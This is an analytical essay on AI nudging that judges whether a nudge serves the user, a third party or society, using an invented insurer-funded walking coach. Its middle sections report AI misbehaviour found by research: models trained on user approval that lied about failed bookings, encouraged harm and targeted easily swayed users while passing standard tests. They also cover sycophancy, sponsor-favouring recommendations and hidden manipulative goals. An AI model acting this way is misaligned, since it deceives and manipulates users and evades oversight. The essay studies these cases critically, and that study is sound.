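# Nudging by AI systems: judging whether it serves the user, a third party or society

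## What an AI nudge is and what there is to judge

Nudging means influencing people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level, and a firm nudges new staff when it enrols them in the pension scheme unless they object. Software now does much of this nudging. Fitness apps, online shops, navigation services and chatbots select which reminder, suggestion or tone a person gets, and AI lets them tailor it to each person and hour of the day. The same technique can serve the user, the company that runs the system or the public, and the user may be unable to tell which.

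### Nudges, defaults and choice architecture

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) supplied the vocabulary. It opens with Carolyn, an invented director of food services, who discovers that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent just by moving them around in a school cafeteria. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, defaults, wording and timing in which a person decides, and a choice architect is whoever organises it. Carolyn cannot avoid being one, because the food has to go somewhere and no layout is neutral.

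Her friends suggest five ways to use the discovery, all of which rely on the same technique. She could arrange the food to leave the students best off, arrange it at random, try to reproduce what they would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit.

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". For example, putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

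A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Many people stay with the default whatever it is, even when much is at stake, so defaults are among the strongest nudges. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish helpful defaults from self-serving ones. Software installers often contain both, with a standard installation that spares users baffling questions and a pre-ticked box that signs them up for marketing emails. A designer can avoid setting a default by forcing people to choose, though Thaler and Sunstein think this suits simple yes-or-no questions better than complicated ones.

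Thaler and Sunstein link these tools to a political view called libertarian paternalism. On this view, institutions may legitimately steer people towards choices that leave them better off, "as judged by themselves" (the paternalist part), as long as people stay free to choose otherwise without much trouble (the libertarian part).

Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge doesn't specify who benefits, and they count salespeople among the choice architects. This definition is easy to confuse with the libertarian paternalist view of what nudges are for. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, write that for Thaler and Sunstein a nudge may only make beneficial decisions more likely or harmful ones harder. That is a fair account of what libertarian paternalists want nudges for, but it isn't part of the definition. The neutral definition is more useful because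 it separates whether something is a nudge from whether anyone should be using it.

### Five ways to get someone to walk more

Suppose the makers of a phone app want an office worker who sits all day to walk more. They could add a twenty-minute walk to her calendar for 12:30 tomorrow and let her delete it with one tap. This is a nudge because she loses no option and pays nothing. If it works, it does so because people tend to leave calendar entries as they are.

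They could instead pay her two euros for every day on which she passes 7,000 steps. That is an incentive, since it changes what the options are worth to her. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish incentives from nudges by whether a perfectly rational agent, whom they call an Econ, would respond. An Econ would respond to the money but ignore the calendar entry. The border isn't always sharp, though. Hiding the sweets on an obscure shelf makes them harder to find, and Thaler and Sunstein concede in a footnote that some nudges do require mental effort. They still count such measures as nudges if the effort is low, but don't specify how low it must be.

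An argument would give the office worker reasons that she could check and then accept or reject on their merits. The app might explain what regular walking does for blood pressure, how large the effect is and for whom. Many messages fall between an argument and a nudge. "It stays dry until two" is true and relevant, but someone chose that fact and when to mention it.

A boost improves a person's own skill at deciding. *Nudging and Boosting* presents boosts as a distinct kind of intervention that, like nudges, uses no fines or force. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* describes the aim as fostering self-control and the ability to decide well. For the office worker, a boost could be a short lesson in tying walks to fixed points of her day, such as the end of lunch. A rough test for telling a boost from a nudge is whether its effect would last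 if she deleted the app. She should keep the planning habit even though the calendar entries would stop.

The fifth possibility is a dark pattern. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they did not mean to do. The working definition in the OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), a report from an organisation of mostly wealthy states, covers business practices that use digital choice architecture to "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice" and that are likely to harm the consumer. It sorts them into seven categories:

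- forced action, such as making people disclose more data than they want to
- interface interference, such as giving visual prominence to the option that suits the business
- nagging
- obstruction, such as making a service hard to cancel
- sneaking, such as adding a charge at the last stage of a purchase
- social proof, such as notices of what other customers are buying
- urgency, such as a countdown timer on a deal

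The app would be using a dark pattern if it asked the office worker every morning for the location data she had already refused to share, or if it hid the cancel button for a paid walking plan behind five screens.

These five can overlap. A pre-ticked box that shares her location with advertisers forbids nothing and takes one tap to avoid, so it fits Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge. The OECD also lists preselected choices among the most common dark patterns. Both labels can be right, because "nudge" describes the method and "dark pattern" describes its effect on the person. A mild-looking practice can still do harm. The OECD reports that mild-looking patterns such as preselection may work as well as nagging and playing on emotions, or better.

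### What AI adds

Early software nudges were simple. While writing their book, Thaler and Sunstein learned that Google was testing a prompt for people whose email mentioned an attachment but had none. The prompt and the rule that triggered it were the same for every user. *The Three Waves of Digital Nudging* (Beermann, 2025) calls such nudges static and distinguishes them from two later waves, the personalised and the dynamic.

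Personalising a nudge takes very little technology. Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, describes a programme of text messages to American school students applying for financial aid. Students who had not started got a message to begin, those halfway through got one to finish, and those who had finished got a reminder about supporting documents. This needed only a short script and an ordinary messaging system. AI matters more for dynamic personalisation, which runs as a loop.

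1. The software builds a profile. Nallur and colleagues list the raw material that a smartphone offers: how often she checks social media, how fast she answers messages, which sites she visits, what mood her typing suggests. Where her own data run thin, the software borrows from users who resemble her.
2. It selects a message and a moment. The message may come from a stock of prepared nudges, or a language model may write a new one.
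3. It records the response, which may be a walk, a dismissal or nothing at all.
4. It updates its estimates and makes whatever worked more likely next time. This step uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods (bandit algorithms are among the simplest) in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay.

With invented figures: if she walks after two of twenty morning messages and after nine of twenty lunchtime ones, the messages drift towards lunchtime.

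Nallur and colleagues write that a phone can determine with high accuracy which nudge is most likely to work on a particular person, though theirs is a position paper. They also report that researchers have no settled method for identifying an individual's cognitive biases, the mental shortcuts on which many nudges rely. This weakens the first claim less than it might seem to, because the loop can detect that a nudge works at lunchtime without anyone knowing why. But "works" means only that the reward went up, and the operator (the company, employer or public body that deploys the system and sets its goal) decides what counts as reward. It could be steps or, equally, minutes spent in the app.

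The legal scholar Karen Yeung named the dynamic form "hypernudge". *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with navigation in Google Maps. Both leave the driver free to do otherwise. The hump treats every vehicle alike, so it also slows down ambulances. Google Maps tracks the car's position and the traffic, and if the driver ignores an instruction, it works out a new one from the car's current position. Yeung writes about this kind of guidance, in which a person still makes the decision, rather than automated systems that decide on a loan by themselves.

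Yeung describes three data flows in a hypernudge. Data about what a person does reshape the choices she is offered. They also go back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for something else. Finally, they feed into patterns across the whole population, which then alter what each person sees. The second flow matters most when asking who benefits, because a nudge that fails to get anyone walking may still give the architect useful data. Scale also differs, since a speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

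Mills accepts much of this picture but thinks that Yeung and those who followed her left the relation between a nudge and a hypernudge unclear. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", so a hypernudge is made up of many nudges rather than being one especially strong nudge. The texts to students don't qualify as a hypernudge because they changed only periodically and only in response to the state of the application. Mills also doubts that a speed hump is a nudge at all, because driving over one at speed can damage a car.

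This affects whether the steering is still easy to avoid. A driver who takes the speed hump too fast is then past it, while one who ignores Google Maps keeps getting new instructions. "Hypernudges follow", as Mills puts it, and often users can escape them only by giving up the service. A prompt that takes three seconds to dismiss is clearly a nudge. But ten of them a day take up about three hours over a year, and a user who wants them to stop may have to delete the app and lose her records (the figures are again invented). Each prompt passes Thaler and Sunstein's test of being easy to avoid, but the series may well fail it. Any judgement of an AI nudge should therefore consider the series as well as the single message. Mills also names two further burdens on users. They struggle to understand how their behaviour changes what they see, and they serve as subjects in experiments that the system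 needs in order to improve.

### What conversation adds

A screen usually shows options side by side, whereas a chatbot presents only the ones it mentions. Someone who asks what to do with a free afternoon and gets one suggestion can still do something else, but the alternatives never came up. In conversation, users also reveal things that no sensor can detect, such as a bad knee or a promise to a daughter. Swiping away a notification ends the matter, at least until the next one, but telling a chatbot "I'm too tired" invites a reply tailored to that excuse.

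An AI system can also nudge through its manner. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2019 guide by volunteer committees of the engineers' association IEEE, names five kinds of cue with which machines can simulate social interaction: physical cues such as facial expressions, psychological cues such as humour, language, social dynamics such as taking turns, and social roles such as tutor or medical adviser. A text-only chatbot can't use physical cues but can use the other four. Nallur and colleagues add that a conversational agent could adjust its speed and replies to magnify a user's biases. The mechanism seems plausible, but they give no trial to show how large the effect would be.

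Conversation also makes it harder to separate nudges from arguments, because the same sentence can be both. A chatbot can give a user reasons that are all true but were chosen as the ones most likely to sway her at that moment.

### The questions that IEEE asked

The nudging part of that guide goes back to a 2017 draft chapter, IEEE's *Affective Computing*, in which a committee considered systems that detect, display or provoke emotion. The committee asked whether such a system may nudge a person for that person's benefit or for someone else's, and whether it may nudge for the good of society, for instance by encouraging gifts to charity. It also asked what happens if a nudging system does not fully understand its context. These questions apply just as well to systems that don't deal with emotion, such as a plain calendar reminder.

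The committee answered mostly with safeguards, and it changed several of them for the first edition of 2019.

| Subject | 2017 draft | 2019 first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Analyse the ethics of the nudging | Analyse the behavioural consequences as well |
| Consent | Opt-in, with explicit consent | The same, and nudging "must not become coercive" |
| What users can find out | What type of nudge they face, for example healthy eating or commercial | Also the facts behind it, and how, why and by whom they were nudged |
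| Accountability | Keep logs, with users' responses where feasible | Keep logs and a clear chain of responsibility that includes human beings |
| Vulnerable people | Extra protection, for children among others | The same, with protection also encouraged where nudges alter long-term behaviour |
| Data | Study whether nudging infantilises people | No collecting or sharing of data on susceptibility to nudges without opt-in consent |
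| Nudges for society | Disclose the intended beneficiaries and any deception or manipulation | The same |
| Context | Tell users apart, adults from children included; evaluate and monitor | The same, and consider permits or certification |

Opt-in here means nudging starts only after the person explicitly agrees to it. The 2019 text is the more demanding of the two overall, especially in its standard that users should be able to check the facts behind a nudge and then consciously accept or reject it.

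The draft listed situations in which nudging might be appropriate, including cases where benefits to the global community outweigh those to the individual. The 2019 edition drops that case but keeps teaching children, treating drug dependency and some healthcare. The committee also redefined manipulation, a disputed term, by no longer requiring that it come at the person's expense. Read literally, the new definition counts every deliberate nudge as manipulation, so it does little to distinguish acceptable nudges from unacceptable ones.

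Both versions include a notice that they express the opinions of committee members, not the position of IEEE. IEEE's draft standard on nudging, P7008, is a separate project. The two versions are best read as a good list of questions. Their recommendations cover at length how to nudge openly, but include little about when a benefit to someone else is reason enough to nudge at all.

### A walking coach that an insurer pays for

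In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a health insurer offers its customers a free walking coach, a chat app built on a language model. The insurer is the operator because it sets the coach's goal and pays a software company to build and maintain it. The coach has access to the phone's step count, location and calendar. It sends up to three messages a day, uses its records to choose a time for a walk and books it by default, and can sound cheerful, worried or disappointed. The insurer wants the average customer to go from 5,000 steps a day to 7,000. It pays 25 euros a year per customer for the coach and expects to save 60 euros a year in claims on each customer who reaches the target. Those customers may become healthier, and the public may benefit from emptier waiting rooms. Customers know the app is free but have not seen the insurer's contract with the software company.

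Judging the coach means answering seven questions in order, because later answers can depend on earlier ones. For example, a customer's consent means little if the insurer has misled her about who benefits.

1. Whom does the nudge serve: the user, a third party (anyone else who gains from it, the insurer included) or society at large?
2. Does that purpose justify steering her?
3. What must she have agreed to, and how easily can she refuse?
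4. What changes when the coach works through emotion, for instance by sounding disappointed?
5. What do the law and technical standards allow?
6. Does the system read her situation correctly, or does it urge a walk on someone with a broken ankle?
7. Does the nudge do what the insurer claims for it, and what result would be reason to switch it off?

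## Establishing whom a nudge serves

The coach could send the message "Time for a walk" to benefit the customer's heart or the insurer's finances, and the wording would be the same. Anyone judging whom it serves, such as a regulator, a journalist or a customer, therefore has to examine the contract, the coach's training and the messages it could have sent instead. Five questions cover most of what they need to find out.

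1. Who pays for the system, and what triggers the payment?
2. Which quantity do its developers train or tune it to raise?
3. Who gains if that quantity rises?
4. Who bears the cost, whether in money, time, health or personal data?
5. What would the system send if the operator gained nothing from it?

Suppose the insurer pays the software company 25 euros a year only for each customer who opens the walking coach every month (all figures for the coach are invented). The company then earns its fee even if those customers never walk. If the insurer saves 60 euros only on each customer who reaches the 7,000-step target, about 42 percent of the customers it pays for must reach the target for it to break even. This gives the insurer a reason to have the coach press hardest on people just short of the target, who may not be the people whose health would gain most.

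The customer gives up her time and her location data, and she risks injury. The insurer shares that risk as long as it pays for her treatment, but if she hurts her knee and changes insurer next year, she will still have the injury and the first insurer will no longer pay to treat it.

The last question on the list is the most useful, because a message can earn money without having been chosen for that reason. The insurer's profit influenced the coach's suggestion to walk only if the coach would otherwise have suggested something else, such as rest.

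*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) implies that this test is too lenient. Lange compares the developers of AI assistants that people rely on for months to trustees. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict already tainted her judgement. By the same reasoning, a coach whose developer has a conflict of interest is suspect even when it sends the right message. That seems a good reason to distrust the next message, but it doesn't help much in sorting the messages already sent, because nearly every commercial operator has some conflict of this kind. The test can at least show where the conflict made a difference.

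### Pro-self, pro-social and mixed nudges

*Public Views on Policies Involving Nudges* (Hagman, Andersson, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) divides nudges into pro-self nudges, which aim at the private welfare of the person nudged, and pro-social nudges, which aim at the welfare of society. *Nudging in the time of coronavirus?*, a study of public support for pandemic measures, describes pro-social nudges as steering people towards socially beneficial behaviour even if it conflicts with their private welfare.

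Hagman and colleagues described nudge policies to 952 people in Sweden and the United States. A majority thought the nudges intruded on freedom of choice, but acceptance of most policies was still high. Acceptance was significantly lower for the pro-social policies, which gives operators a motive to present any nudge as being for the user's own good.

These labels come from a debate about public policy and don't cover a company's profit. Most commercial nudges serve more than one party. A company seldom keeps paying for a nudge that earns it nothing, and users tend to abandon a service that doesn't benefit them, so the nudges that last usually benefit both. The walking coach may even serve the customer, the insurer and the public at once.

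Advertising in chatbots has the same structure. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that earns money by showing ads. A better service makes the ads more valuable, but the ads make the service less valuable to users. This platform has a reason to be useful, but also to be less useful than it could be, for instance by favouring a sponsored product that fits the user's needs less well.

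In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a user's interests conflict with a sponsor's. In one test, models could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. According to a summary on the marketing site Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time, although their instructions only suggested favouring the sponsor. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The operator's instructions are therefore not enough to establish whom a nudge serves, because models differ widely in how often they favour the sponsor.

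### The hidden weight

A small calculation shows how much the coach's choice of message depends on that weight. The coach knows that a customer has a sore knee, and it can send her one of three messages, each worth something to her and something to the insurer. The example assumes these values, because deciding what counts as a benefit to her is a separate, hard question. The coach picks the message with the highest score, which is the message's value to her plus *w* times its value to the insurer.

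| Message | Value to user | Value to insurer | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest today" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Take a short walk" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| "Keep your streak" | −1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 7 |

Rest scores higher than the short walk when 3 > 2 + 2*w*, or *w* < 0.5. The short walk scores higher than the streak when 2 + 2*w* > −1 + 4*w*, or *w* < 1.5. So the coach recommends rest when *w* is below 0.5, the short walk when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the streak when it is above 1.5. The customer, her knee and the menu of messages are the same in all three cases, and only *w*, which she can't see, is different.

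In the middle range, a customer who takes the short walk gains 2, so the insurer can truthfully tell her that the coach's advice was good for her. But she would have gained 3 by resting. A judge will miss this by comparing the coach's message with no message, and should instead compare it with the message that would have been best for her.

A single message rarely reveals *w*. When her knee is fine, a walk may well be best for both her and the insurer, and then a coach with a high *w* behaves exactly like one with a *w* of zero. Even months of such days don't show whose interests the coach serves. The evidence comes from days when the two interests diverge. If the coach knows about the knee and still urges her to keep her streak, its *w* must be at least 1.5 in this example.

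It also wouldn't help much for the insurer to announce its *w* without the scales used to measure both sides' gains. If the insurer measured its own gains in units half as large, its values would become 0, 4 and 8, and the thresholds would drop to 0.25 and 0.75. A *w* of 1, which used to produce a short walk, would then produce the streak.

In many systems, the weight *w* results from the data and rewards that the developers used, and no engineer set it directly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of a financial agent built for efficiency that treats rich and vulnerable customers differently because its optimisation criteria implicitly favour profit. This can happen without anyone intending it, so an operator may be sincere but wrong when it denies putting its own interests first.

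### When a proxy replaces the goal

The calculation assumed that the coach has a measure of what each message is worth to the customer, but no sensor measures this. Developers instead use something they can count, such as clicks, time spent or approval, and the system optimizes for that.

Suppose customers open the message "Keep your streak" 60 times out of 100, "Take a short walk" 40 times and "Rest today" 20 times. A coach rewarded for each message opened will settle on the streak message. Its trained goal is then to get messages opened, even if the insurer's declared goal is still health and the insurer gave no weight to its own profit.

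Lange separates the measures developers use by the problem they cause. Measures that track benefit to the user create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction is an imperfect stand-in for benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if a developer knows the measure fails and leaves it uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Engagement measures that the developer ties to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

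Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp, has been open about using engagement to develop its social chat models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of these models, which the company "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The company tracked breadth, roughly how regularly a person used the product during a test week, and depth, how much people used it if they used it at all. The best versions raised depth by up to 19.4 percent. Developers can't train a model directly on such figures, so Nie and colleagues built reward models, which are programs that score replies. They based these mainly on annotators' judgements about which of two replies was more engaging.

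Such a score can fail, as it did with Version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, while successful versions had typically reached 50 to 65 percent. But depth fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the chat model had exploited quirks of the reward model, and they capped the win rate at 65 percent for later versions.

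They could catch this failure because they measured engagement separately, in randomised tests. The tests were much less suited to detecting a gap between engagement and users' welfare, because breadth and depth were themselves the main indicators of success. This is perhaps defensible in an entertainment chat product, as people who keep using it presumably enjoy it. For a walking coach, time in the app is a very poor measure of health, and may be time the customer didn't spend walking.

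### Training on approval

Relying on user approval can go wrong, though it looks like a safer measure because users give it themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. The team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played these users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

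Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the trained model began telling them that the booking had gone through. In the conversations about personal problems, it encouraged violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted to hear that.

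Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2 percent of users were gameable, the model used cues in their background to target them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Averaging over all users is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

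The attempted repairs only partly worked. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, this stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such nudges are harder to detect than lies, and they avoided the bad rating just as well.

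This experiment had no real users, and some of its conversations were deliberately artificial. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people rate chatbots this way, which is a modest assumption. They also found the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are small by current standards.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model on people's preferences, and proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions that contain a false premise, and 20 of them accept the premise. If 5 of the 10 highest-scoring answers accept it, training will push the model towards agreement, because the share is 50 percent among the top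 answers and only 20 percent overall. A developer could make this comparison before training. The makers of the walking coach, for instance, could check whether messages that tell an injured person to carry on are overrepresented among those that customers rate highest.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update a few days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

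The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before the launch are relevant to what a judge should accept as evidence. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the checks tested for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results, and it relied on the results. It completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version,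 which took about a day.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed. Still, unlike the simulation, the episode involved a very large number of real people and a comparison test that recorded their approval as a success. It also shows that a nudge can benefit no one. The company had to withdraw its product, and users got bad advice even though their approval had counted in the product's favor.

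Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches based on testers' judgement even when the numbers look good. It also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with advice that people come to regret. But satisfaction is still only a proxy for benefit, and a customer may never connect her worn-out knee with a coach she liked.

### What to ask the operator for

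Reading the messages is the obvious way to check a nudging system, and it isn't a reliable one. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss everyday questions with a chatbot. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, which either served the system's owner at the user's expense or was prosocial. Shen and colleagues then applied existing methods for spotting manipulative tactics in the text, and found that the results did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. A judge therefore needs records from inside the company:

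- the contracts between operator and developer, including bonuses and whatever triggers payment
- every signal that enters the training or tuning of the system, with its weight, its scale and the dates of any changes
- logs of the messages that the system considered and their scores, as well as the message it sent
- results for small groups of users, especially those who are easy to influence, in addition to averages
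- the record of each decision to launch, with any objections from testers

The most telling evidence comes from rerunning the system's past choices. The operator samples logged situations in which its interests and the user's diverge, such as days when the user has a sore knee, and has the system choose again with the operator's gain set to zero. The share of messages that change directly measures how often that gain determined the choice. This test is easy if the gain is a separate term in a formula, but much harder if the developers trained a language model on engagement, because the model has no such term to switch off. They would have to train a second version on a better measure of benefit and compare the two.

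Chatbot users can run a crude version of this check themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the sponsor's advantage in every model. This defence did not apply to harmful sponsored products. It also depends on the user suspecting something and asking, whereas the coach's reminders arrive unasked.

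The same records would let outsiders test public promises. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* lists, among the company's advertising principles, a promise not to optimise for time spent. Both are claims about training and selection, so a list of reward signals and a rerun without the ads would provide strong evidence for or against them.

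Such records also have weaknesses. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the necessary logs may belong to a company other than the one being examined, that documentation easily becomes outdated as the software changes, and that a detailed log is itself a form of surveillance. The coach's log would contain the customer's movements and her complaints about her knee. It is better to give the log to an independent reviewer with restricted access than to the insurer, which could use the data to set her premium.

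Lange also asks for independent review, an audit trail, and a separation between the teams responsible for engagement and those that design the user experience. These measures only shield decisions from the conflict. Lange holds that a developer must remove a conflict where it can, and must stop the activity if it can neither remove the conflict nor neutralise it. The insurer could remove one conflict quite cheaply by paying the software company a flat fee, so that nobody earns more when customers open the app more often. The insurer would still have its own interest in the 7,000 steps, and would need the rerun to address that. If it can't or won't produce one, the sensible working assumption is that the coach serves whoever gains when the trained quantity rises.

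## Nudging people for their own benefit

Suppose the insurer pays the software company a flat fee, and rerunning the coach's past choices with the insurer's gain left out changes none of its messages. The coach then serves the customer, at least by the measure of benefit its developers chose. But the customer did not choose that measure, and whether her own good justifies steering her depends largely on who decides what benefits her and how they decide it.

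### The case for choice engines

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, has argued for using AI to steer people for their own benefit in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), *Brave new world?* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026). He calls the tools choice engines. A user tells one about herself and what she wants, and it recommends an option or a short list. A simple form that suggests laptops under three pounds would qualify, and so would a large language model.

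Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. In the 2024 draft of *Brave New World?*, Sunstein describes some that only offer a menu, some that put "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks in front of a choice they rate as bad, and some that forbid it. He calls the extra clicks "light patterns" if they help the consumer. They look the same as the obstruction on the OECD's list of dark patterns, so it matters how anyone can tell whether they help.

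Sunstein's main reason for steering people is that their choices can harm their future selves, a harm called an internality. One cause is present bias, the tendency to neglect the future more than any reasonable discount rate would explain. He cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A customer of the walking coach may skip today's walk for a similar reason, since the effort comes now and the stiff back years later.

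His reason for using AI is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they should help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A choice engine could leave people alone if they need no help, and it could personalise defaults, for instance by enrolling a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old in different pension plans.

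The argument has six premises:

1. People often make choices that cost their future selves more than they gain now. (Empirical)
2. A person's future losses are her own losses, so ignoring them is a mistake. (Philosophical)
3. AI can tell which of her choices are mistakes of this kind. (Empirical, once someone has defined a mistake)
4. Tailored steering corrects these mistakes better than labels, bans or leaving her alone. (Empirical)
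5. She can decline at little cost. (Empirical, and easy to check for each product)
6. Steering that improves a person's life and leaves her free to decline is justified. (Moral)

The evidence for internalities is mixed. Sunstein also cites research finding that car buyers respond strongly to petrol prices, and he writes that present bias "has to be demonstrated, not simply asserted". He openly assumes that a person remains the same self over time.

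The premise that AI can detect mistakes has the least support. Sunstein asked ChatGPT which large dog would suit a house in a suburb and found the answer excellent. That shows a chatbot can match options to stated tastes, which is much easier than distinguishing a bias from a preference. He warns that language models share some human biases, that a choice engine may be too coarse, and that its designers may be self-interested. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it produced ten techniques.

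Freedom to decline is partly a safeguard against such failures. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein also ties it to autonomy and dignity. He argues that because people care about different things, they should keep a high degree of choice even where internalities exist. The safeguard is imperfect because some people who stay with a default have good reason to decline it.

### When does the person judge?

By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein concedes that this could mean their judgement before the nudge, their judgement afterwards, or the judgement they would reach with full information and no biases. He uses invented cases to show when the differences matter.

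Nudges often help people do what they already want to do. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages to remind him. He welcomes the reminders both before and after he gets them. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't, until gruesome pictures on the packet put him off. He knows he has a self-control problem, and he too is glad of the help.

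Jonathan is a harder case because he approves of the nudge only afterwards. He liked making phone calls while driving until he saw a set of vivid warnings, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

Mary has no settled preference between health plans. If the default is the cheap Bronze plan, she likes it and stays. If the default is the expensive Gold plan, she likes that and stays. Asking her beforehand which plan she prefers gives no answer, and afterwards she approves of whichever one she got.

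The remaining option is to ask what Mary would choose if she were fully informed and unbiased. A planner can't observe that choice and has to estimate it. Sunstein accepts that cases like hers require some direct inquiry into welfare, or evidence of what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He maintains that the standard still limits planners, because it rules out defaults that people end up disliking. This limit is weak if people come to like most of the defaults they are given.

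### Is there a true preference to recover?

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden raises the more fundamental objection that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard.

One reading covers people who admit to weakness of will. Thaler once removed a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner, and his guests, who had been eating them too fast, thanked him. Sugden agrees that they wanted the nudge. The other appeals to latent preferences, the ones a person would reveal if she made no errors. Sugden's example is Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes that he eats sensibly. An expert may be right that Bill is harming his heart, and nudging him may be justified. But Bill doesn't call his diet a mistake, so the nudge would rest on the expert's judgement rather than his own.

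*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) questions whether latent preferences exist. It describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money put a median value of $3.12 on the mug. Students who had first received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational because both groups faced the same outcomes, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the error. To call either figure the students' true valuation, an economist has to imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each student, and psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

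Infante and colleagues allow for exceptions. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive tariff, it is reasonable to call that a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price independently of how anyone perceives them. A choice engine for energy tariffs is therefore much easier to justify than a walking coach, since there is no such ranking between a lunchtime walk and lunch with a colleague.

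*The econ within or the econ above* defends reconstructing preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the dubious psychology, but it seems less helpful in the mug example, because a student could be coherent at either price.

Sunstein replies that many people do have settled goals and that self-control problems are common. He asked roughly 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said yes. In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, however small, in any area of life. The question also began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge.

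Sugden prefers to count how many people use tools that restrain them. He cites a betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1 percent of the total. This evidence isn't decisive either, since many of the firm's users may have no gambling problem and some who do may avoid the button. Both men's evidence is fairly thin, and the operator of a coach could ask each customer directly.

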